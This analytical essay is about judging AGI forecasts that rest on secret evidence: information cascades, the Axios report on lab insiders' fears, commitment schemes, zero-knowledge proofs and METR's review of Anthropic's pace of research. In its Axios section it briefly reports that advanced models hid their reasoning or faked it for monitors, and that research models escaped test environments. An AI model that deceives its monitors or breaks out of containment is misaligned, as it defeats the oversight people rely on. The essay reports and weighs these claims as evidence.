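When each hint is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If a hundred people compared their hints instead, the majority would almost certainly be right. The crowd does worse because people stop revealing their hints after the first few choices.

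The problem is worse when the best-informed person goes first. If Ann's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Bob should copy Ann even if his own hint points the other way. Everyone after him should do the same, so the whole crowd will be right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the later people would be better off if Ann were slightly less reliable than they are, because Bob would then use his own evidence. A respected insider who announces a date early may therefore leave a community knowing less than if the insider had first let others write down their own dates.

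Cascades are easy to break because so little evidence supports them. A new piece of public evidence can break one even if it is weaker than one person's hint. A New Mexico village may be an example. By 1947, two years after a hybrid corn arrived there, 60% of the corn growers had switched to it. It yielded three times as much as the old corn, but by 1949 only 3% were still growing it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

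### The hushed timelines of 2019

In a 2019 online discussion, someone asked whether the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, privately expected AGI very soon. The person had heard this from at least two sources.

One commenter suspected that something like a cascade was under way. Since about 2017, the commenter had heard people in the safety community speak in hushed tones about how worried they were, but rarely explain why. Many people seemed to believe that AGI was close because they had seen their leaders become frightened. The commenter compared them to a herd running from a jaguar. Most of the animals don't stop to look, which is often sensible, because the others are probably running for a reason. But when people asked the leaders why they thought AGI was close, the leaders were very secretive, and many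 well-connected people even advised against sharing information about timelines.

The commenter knew from experience that a confident leader may know little. After getting off a train at an unfamiliar station, the commenter had sometimes guessed where the exit was and walked off confidently, and everyone else had followed.

Secrecy about timelines allows information cascades to form. Outsiders could see that some people had stopped saving for retirement or had changed jobs, but not the evidence behind these choices. The commenter accepted that some secrets are necessary, but worried that so many people were acting on an idea while insiders advised one another not to share what others would need to judge it.

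Participants also discussed a rumour that the short timelines had come from one person. One commenter had heard that Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive, talked a lot about short timelines at a conference, and that afterwards everyone was scared, including MIRI. The commenter had heard this from machine learning researchers who were there, not from anyone at MIRI. An anonymous post repeated the claim in a more hostile form. Another participant replied that the idea of MIRI deferring to Amodei on timelines was "not even remotely reasonable". This surprised the first commenter, who had half-believed the rumour for about two years and had heard little to contradict it.

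There was some public evidence against the rumour. In March 2016 Yudkowsky had written that, judging by his own plans, he seemed to be preparing for AGI in 8 to 40 years, though he thought nobody could name the year with any confidence. MIRI had given mostly public reasons for its change of view in 2017, and said in 2018 that its staff disagreed about timelines. But the person who asked the original question replied that these statements didn't sound like the private information they had heard about.

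Nobody in the discussion could show whether MIRI's leaders had formed their views separately. An outsider in 2019 should therefore have given their agreement little more weight than one well-informed person's opinion, which was still worth something. Later progress in AI doesn't settle whether there was a cascade, because a cascade can easily lead people to the right answer. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, the crowd is right roughly three-quarters of the time.

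### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

All of these problems arise in the Axios report on employees' fears about unreleased models. Mills bundled several claims together, and outsiders have good evidence for only some of them.

It was already close to certain that Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than the public could use. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and mathematicians could check Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had also described an unreleased model on the record in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used "Model 2" heavily and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company said Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely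 trains without intending to release them. So a model being unreleased is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

Mills also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. The sources are reliable on this point because people know their own opinions. Some of their colleagues had already said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

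"Many" is harder to interpret. Mills had more than two dozen sources. If 5,000 people could have spoken and only 2% of them were worried, that would still be 100 people, which is plenty for a determined reporter. Contented employees also have less reason to call a journalist. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This might be because senior people see more of the evidence, because they have spent longer among worried colleagues, or because people who were worried about AI joined first.

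Employees' warnings can go against their own interests, which is a reason to take them more seriously than a company's marketing. Many employees presumably own shares in the company, which earns nothing from the public on a model it doesn't release. Anonymous sources also risk their jobs if their employer identifies them. But people may enjoy believing that they have built something terrifyingly powerful. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than his statement that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", which someone running a marketing stunt would also say.

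The most important claim for safety is that the models are difficult or impossible to control. Mills's sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote out a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't examine the tests behind these reports, although the companies had already disclosed that research models had broken out of test environments. One researcher argued that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Outsiders can judge that argument without seeing any secret model, because it is a general one.

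Multiplying the sources' likelihood ratios together would be a serious mistake, because people at one company have probably seen many of the same tests. The 24 people may therefore amount to two bodies of evidence, one from each company. If each person had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying all 24 would give about 280 billion, but two bodies of evidence would give at most 3 × 3 = 9. Even 9 is probably too high, because employees of both companies read the same news and the same warnings from colleagues.

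Earlier reports may also share sources with this one. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who told Axios in August that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally right now". The same person may have spoken to Mills in November. The sources are anonymous for their protection, so readers can't tell how many there are.

For a forecast of AGI, the question is whether the companies are further ahead than the public evidence suggests. Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, but also that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that the companies were further ahead than they appeared, and put AGI by the end of 2028 at 55% if they were and 40% if they weren't. The table shows how the outsider's forecast would change, using illustrative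 numbers:

| How the outsider treats the report | Chance that the companies are further ahead | Forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading it | 50% | 47.5% |
| As one source (ratio of 3) | 75% | about 51% |
| As two independent sources (ratio of 9) | 90% | 53.5% |
| As certain proof | 100% | 55% |

The range is only 7.5 points wide because the outsider had already accounted for the public evidence, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from four days earlier. An outsider who had missed that news would learn more from the report, but could learn most of it from the proof.

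The report could matter more to someone deciding whether companies should stop training new models, but Mills found that some insiders think the control problem is fixable while others want training to stop entirely. The companies' replies don't resolve this disagreement. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Insiders on both sides have probably seen much the same tests, so an outsider who knows only that they disagree has no reason to favour either view.

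## Can a group prove that it has a result without publishing it?

Outsiders could better assess a report like Mills's if the companies proved parts of it without releasing their models. In the 2022 discussion, Taylor named three ways to support a claim to a secret: demonstrate what it makes possible, have a third party evaluate it, or do public work that is impressive in the same way. Astronomers, gamblers and cryptographers have found other ways. The weakest methods show only that someone wrote something down by a certain date, while the strongest can show that a hidden result is real.

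### Galileo's anagram and the French sealed notes

On 25 July 1610 Galileo saw what looked like a small companion on each side of Saturn. He wanted the credit but wasn't ready to reveal the discovery, so he sent Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of letters, as MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* recounts. In the right order, the 37 letters made a Latin sentence meaning that the highest planet (Saturn, the most distant then known) was threefold. If a rival had announced the same thing, Galileo could have unscrambled the letters to show that he knew first.

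Kepler took the message to be about Mars, according to Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars*. His solution, a line of bad Latin hailing the twin children of Mars, used the same 37 letters. An anagram therefore doesn't tie its author to one text. A dishonest astronomer could wait for someone else's discovery and then try to rearrange the letters into a sentence claiming it. Galileo's sentence was also wrong, because he had seen Saturn's rings. The anagram was good evidence of when he made his claim, but it wasn't evidence that the claim was true.

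An astronomer who discovered such a mistake in time could just forget about the anagram, as the computer science magazine cs4fn points out, so astronomers had to unscramble only their successes.

Since 1735 the French Academy of Sciences has offered a more secure method. Anyone can leave a sealed note in its archive and ask for it to be opened later. Under the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a note establishes the date of a discovery without publication but confers no patent rights, and the Academy opens unclaimed notes after at least 100 years. Pour la Science (2013) counts more than 18,000 notes up to 2012. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then serving in the French army, deposited one about an equation for random motion. He died a few months later. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, other mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer.

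Other notes contained less than their authors thought. In 1901 Charles Bertolus proposed replacing the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals such as tungsten. He was right, but he didn't mention the main difficulty, which was making thin filaments from such a brittle metal. Mass production began only after 1910, once an engineer at General Electric had worked out how.

In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. He had deposited sealed notes with the French Academy of Sciences before publishing four of his papers on it. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, but Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays, which didn't exist. Blondlot never asked the Academy to open his notes, and by then priority for the discovery no longer mattered.

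### How a hash commitment works

A sealed note is only as reliable as the archive that holds it. A cryptographic commitment does the same job without an archive. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a hash of 64 characters. Capitalizing a single letter gives a very different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

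Alice, the researcher from the 2019 discussion who has a dangerous reason to expect AGI soon, could use a hash like this:

1. She writes down her reason and the forecast it supports.
2. She adds a long random string of characters and keeps a copy of it.
3. She runs the text and the string together through the hash function.
4. She publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that she can't edit.
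5. In 2030 she publishes the text and the string, and anyone can run them through the same function to see whether the hash matches.

The hash hides the text because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from it. But if Alice hashed only a whole-number probability, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. Adding the random string prevents this because the reader would have to guess the string too.

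The hash also makes it impractical for Alice to swap in a different text later. To do that, she would need two different texts with the same hash, and finding such a pair for SHA-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 10 trillion years.

If AGI didn't arrive on time, Alice couldn't change her explanation, because everyone would see which reason she had relied on. But until 2030 they would know only that she had written something, which might be nonsense.

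### Committing to every answer

A forecaster can guarantee an apparently perfect score on ten yes-or-no questions about AI by committing to all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, each from a different anonymous account, and later revealing only the correct set. That set's hash will match and its date will be genuine. Someone who committed to a single set of answers chosen by coin toss would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score.

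A forecaster can make many cryptographic commitments and later open only the ones that turned out to be right. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because each commitment is valid. Readers need to know how many there were. The forecaster can help by publishing them all in one list under their own name and promising to open every one on a fixed date, so that readers can count any that stay closed as failures. Readers still have to trust that there isn't a second list elsewhere.

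### Anthropic's list of software flaws

Anthropic began using commitments for undisclosed software flaws in April 2026. It said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. More than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published the hashes of 15 reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also warned that the hashes proved nothing about the files, which "could be empty".

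By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 hashes, each of one finding's details, and the company reported that maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn. These rules address part of the selective-reveal problem because readers can count the withdrawals. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only a hash and a date.

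The "date committed" is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash. Outsiders should therefore rely on the date when someone outside the company first saved a copy of the hash.

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with other evidence in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. These counts give some reason for doubt, but a withdrawal doesn't always mean a mistake. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the details, because the edited version needs a new hash. Garrity's figures on severity are harder to explain away. Among flaws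 that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the hashes and had to rely on people who had read the reports.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said, without publishing any cryptographic commitment, that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If each company had published a hash of its findings when it made them, outsiders could eventually have checked the dates and had some evidence that the discoveries were separate. A hash made with a proper random string would have revealed nothing about the methods to attackers, but it wouldn't have shown that the attacks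 worked.

### Putting money on it

Alice can commit to a forecast she doesn't believe, since being wrong in 2030 may do her very little harm. With a bet, she would also lose money if she were wrong. If she stakes $300 to win $700, she should expect to make money only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. Taking the bet gives outsiders some evidence that her probability is at least that high.

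Two people who disagree can both expect to gain from the same bet. Christiano put the chance of Olympiad gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. If Christiano had bet $88 against it and Yudkowsky had bet $12 on it, each would have expected to gain $4. An onlooker would have learned that one of them was above 12% and the other below it, but not the reasons for either forecast.

A stake is good evidence of belief only when it is large compared with what the speaker gains from being believed. A company that privately gave its forecast a 10% chance would expect to lose $800,000 on a $1 million bet at even odds, but it might still make the bet if the publicity would persuade investors to put in another $50 million.

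Another problem with bets about catastrophe is that nobody can collect after one. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't wiped out humanity by 2030. But doubling over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who needed a loan might accept those terms without expecting any catastrophe.

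A group can also stake something on its claim by acting on it. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than the statement alone. It is weaker evidence about the companies' own discoveries, because the US government was urging everyone to make the same move.

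### Prediction markets and company insiders

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at roughly 30%. An employee who knows that a product will launch tomorrow can buy contracts at 30 cents and keep buying as the price rises. Everyone else can then see from the price that somebody is confident, even though the employee has published nothing.

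Prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason, describing their trades as a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a February 2026 Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't identify the employee or describe the trades.

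Outsiders watching the price on a prediction market can't easily tell an insider from a confident trader without inside knowledge. *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026) describes a video editor who traded about $4,000 on Kalshi with "near-perfect" success, so the editor's knowledge may well have been good. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market, bet $309,486, according to Ground News. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any of the traders worked at OpenAI.

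Insider trading also damages the market that reveals the information. Every dollar an insider wins comes from someone who didn't have the information, and people who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading. An employee who can delay a launch might bet on the delay and then cause it. A trade can also expose what the employer wanted to keep secret.

A company could avoid some of this by running a prediction market for its own staff and publishing only the price. Outsiders would then have a forecast based on private evidence, which they could later score against what happened. They would still have to trust the company to publish the price even when it was embarrassing, and staff who work in the same office and own stock in the company might make the same mistakes.

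Most of the known cases also concern things an insider can know for certain, such as a launch date or the contents of a video. Nobody at OpenAI knows for certain when AGI will arrive. An employee's bet on the date would show how confident the employee was, which outsiders might reasonably want to know, but not whether that confidence was justified.

### Results that anyone can check

Some work is hard to do but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When an AI's output is like this, the company can publish the output and keep the model secret.

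The clearest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines. People could check the proof without having access to Anthropic's model or trusting the company, though they still had to make sure that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement far shorter than the proof.

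A month earlier, an internal Anthropic model had produced a proof about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could do substantially better. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), showing how to solve the problem in about n to the power 1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead. The improvement has no practical value, but it showed that the assumption was false, and other specialists could see why by reading the paper.

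Such results are strong evidence of ability. A model can't have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data, because nobody had written one. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument for testing models on undiscovered software flaws. Luck is also a poor explanation for millions of correct steps. A checked proof shows that a particular result exists and is correct, which settles the first two of the five links between a secret and a date for that result.

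Proof that a group has a result doesn't show how much people helped produce it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That July, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which its researchers found using Mythos Preview. The company also shared some of the instructions its staff had typed while working on HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes one person complaining that the models assumed the problem was impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". Others repeatedly refused to let the model switch to an easier target. Readers could not have learned this from the finished attack.

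Outsiders also can't see the cost or the number of failures. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. But they had made a thousand runs, at a total cost of almost $20,000, and couldn't have known beforehand which one would succeed. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so neither figure is exactly the cost of finding the flaw. A company that published only the flaw could have quoted either figure or left out the cost entirely.

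One proof shows that a model could do something by November 2026. It doesn't show the rate of progress, which is the most important missing fact for a forecast. Outsiders can't tell whether the previous model almost managed it or was nowhere near, so they can't infer a trend. Carlini and colleagues reported that, from the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the older Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This comparison is much better evidence of progress than any one attack, but the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, so outsiders had to take the counts on trust.

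A company could reduce these doubts without publishing its work. Outsiders could write 50 new problems and give the company a few hours to return whatever its model produced, including the failures. The company couldn't choose the problems, and the deadline would limit how much its staff could help. It could also publish a hash of the model's weights beforehand, so an inspector could later confirm which model it had committed to. If it repeated the exercise every three months with problems of similar difficulty, outsiders could see a rough trend. They still wouldn't know how much computing power the company had used for each answer.

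### Zero-knowledge proofs

A group can't safely prove that it has a result by publishing the output when the output is the dangerous part. The zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s, offers a way around this problem by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man has excellent evidence that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which is red. Modern versions of this proof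 replace the conversation with a single file that anyone can check.

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for an unpublished research result. The result concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, and which a large enough quantum computer could break. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says he had found a way to carry out such attacks with a tenth of the resources, using a better method for a crucial step, point addition. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met resistance because the details might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to prove the result without publishing those details.

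Google also wanted people to believe the numbers. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues that unsupported estimates can themselves harm a cryptocurrency by frightening its users, so announcing a figure without evidence wasn't enough.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) has the clearest explanation of the method. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret quantum circuit, a list of instructions for a quantum computer, and simulates it on 9,024 random inputs. The program stops with an error if any answer is wrong, and it counts the circuit's operations and its qubits, the units of quantum memory. Google ran the program on its secret circuits using software that produces a proof of everything the program did. Anyone could then confirm that Google had one circuit that passed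 the test with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a demanding type of operation, and another that passed with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

The 9,024 tests are enough to catch common errors but not very rare ones. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have practically no chance of passing them all. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time (0.9999⁹⁰²⁴). Such rare failures matter little here, because an attacker could tolerate them.

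Then Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better circuit. The forgery passed Google's own checks and appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when the circuit really used almost 6 million of these gates. One bug let an invalid instruction carry out a gate without the program counting it. Another let Ryan use the same qubit as both input and output, which erased its contents in a way a real quantum circuit can't. Google fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect its scientific claims, but for about two weeks its proof had been weaker evidence than it looked. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees only that the secret passed the published test, so outsiders need to examine the test as carefully as they would have examined the secret.

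The secret lasted about two months. At the start of June, the French researcher André Schrottenloher, who had read the Google team's earlier papers, published circuits that needed similar resources. One of those papers explained a multiplication technique that also worked for point addition. (The science journalist Manon Bischoff says in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, perhaps counting from the discovery of the bugs.)

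Gidney now thinks the team should simply have published the result. The proof drew attention to a tiny field, and people solve problems faster once they know that a solution exists, which even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals. Gidney added that such a proof also identifies people who could be threatened for the solution.

An AI company could in principle use the same method to prove that a secret model gets a certain score on a public test. This would be very difficult, because the software has to prove every step of the computation. Google's test involved about 150 billion simulated operations (17 million for each of 9,024 inputs). A language model that uses 100 billion weights at a time does roughly 200 billion calculations to produce a single word. The two kinds of operation aren't equivalent, but proving the result of a full test would take an enormous amount of computation. The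 proof also wouldn't show whether the test questions had been in the training data, or how many other models the company had tried first.

### From a proven ability to a date

Google's successful proof still leaves open when a large enough machine will exist. The smaller circuit needs 1,175 logical qubits (qubits protected against errors). According to Bischoff, the record in July 2026 was just under 100. The number therefore has to grow about twelvefold, which takes a little more than three and a half doublings. A large enough machine will arrive in early 2030 if the number doubles every year, or in the second half of 2033 if it doubles every two years. The hardware also has to become reliable enough to perform millions of operations in a row, which could take longer than reaching the required number of qubits in either case.

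The zero-knowledge proof does not favor any of these dates over the others. Gidney, who knew the secret circuits better than almost anyone, put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. Someone who expected slower hardware progress could have accepted every number in the proof and still put the chance at 5%.

Forecasts of AGI have the same gap, and it is probably wider, because people agree less about what counts as AGI than about what a code-breaking quantum computer has to do. A company might commit to its forecast, bet heavily on it, and prove that its secret model can do a month of a researcher's work in a day. An outsider could accept all of this and still doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030, because the next step might need more computing power than anyone has built, or abilities that the test didn't measure. The company would have to argue for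 its forecast, because there is no finished computation to check.

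## Can an independent reviewer examine the evidence for the public?

A company that won't publish the argument for its forecast can still show it to an independent reviewer. The public then relies on the reviewer's word instead of the company's. This is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and has no stake in the conclusion, but the review's value also depends heavily on what the company lets the reviewer see and repeat.

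The most ambitious attempt so far is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to the company's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

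METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR knew the unreleased models only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never asked to try them. Anthropic could also turn down any request METR made.

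One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders who plot a company's progress have to use release dates, so they miss any model the company never releases. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the internal models makes that conclusion much harder to believe. It also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

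METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public information could appear in the report.

### What METR found

Most of the METR team, though not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can mark, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny give the main figures:

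| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The index is Anthropic's version of one that the research group Epoch AI designed to put the results of many tests on a single scale. METR compared how steeply Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would be 1.9.

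The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that the size of a point on the scale, unlike a metre, depends on assumptions about how hard the questions are. Suppose that new models can answer a batch of questions that the old ones couldn't. Those answers might add 11 points a year if the analyst assumes that the questions are only slightly harder than the earlier ones, or 29 if the analyst assumes that they are far harder. METR tried a range of such assumptions and thought that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on some of the tests, so those tests can't measure much further improvement.

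The choice of starting period also matters, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. If its normal pace was 12 points a year and it managed only 10 in that period, a later pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the slow pace but only about 1.6 times the normal one. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

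Press coverage left out much of this. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the figure applied only to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters for forecasting AGI because much of research is deciding which task to specify.

### Twelve times as fast at work

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. In informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had good reason to, since programmers in its own 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

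But even if the staff are right, the company could still be only twice as fast. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would take half as long. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now tried far more ideas. Researchers still have to wait for a computer to run those experiments, and many will fail.

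METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors 0.2 times. Without AI, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland and colleagues gave the same figure in their November forecast.

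Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli (2026), an outsider, argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's 80% is nevertheless too high, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will want more computing power to test them.

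Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its research computing, progress becomes exactly twice as fast. AI's labour alone would produce 46% of that increase, and the extra computing alone 37%. The remaining 17% requires both, so AI's share is 46% without this overlap or 63% with it. Tadepalli calculates that it is below half. The formula also gives a reason to doubt the emoji polls, because twelve times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast even without extra computing, which is well above METR's estimate.

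Because Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power, Tadepalli assumes that it did. This is plausible but unmeasured, and the company's records would show whether it is true. The answer could affect policy, because Tadepalli thinks a lower share for AI strengthens the case for laws that restrict research computing.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and METR couldn't overrule it. But METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It used that right at the top of the report, where it wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted the information because it was confidential and could help its rivals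 move faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see the part of the argument based on test scores, but little of the rest. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

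Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. For a forecast, this is at least as important as the present pace. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, progress could keep getting faster unless something such as a shortage of computing power gets in the way. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so a reader who suspects that METR overlooked a particular one can't check whether METR considered it.

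Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that METR could make only part of its argument public, and that the full case is stronger. This may be right, since METR's judgement rested on more than the index. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so an outsider who could read everything might end up less confident.

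The arrangement protected readers from one kind of deception. If the evidence had contradicted Anthropic's public statements, the company could have deleted the evidence but not METR's conclusion. Anthropic had more influence over which questions METR could answer. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. By then, METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this that it could publish. Readers know that METR planned the check, but they can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

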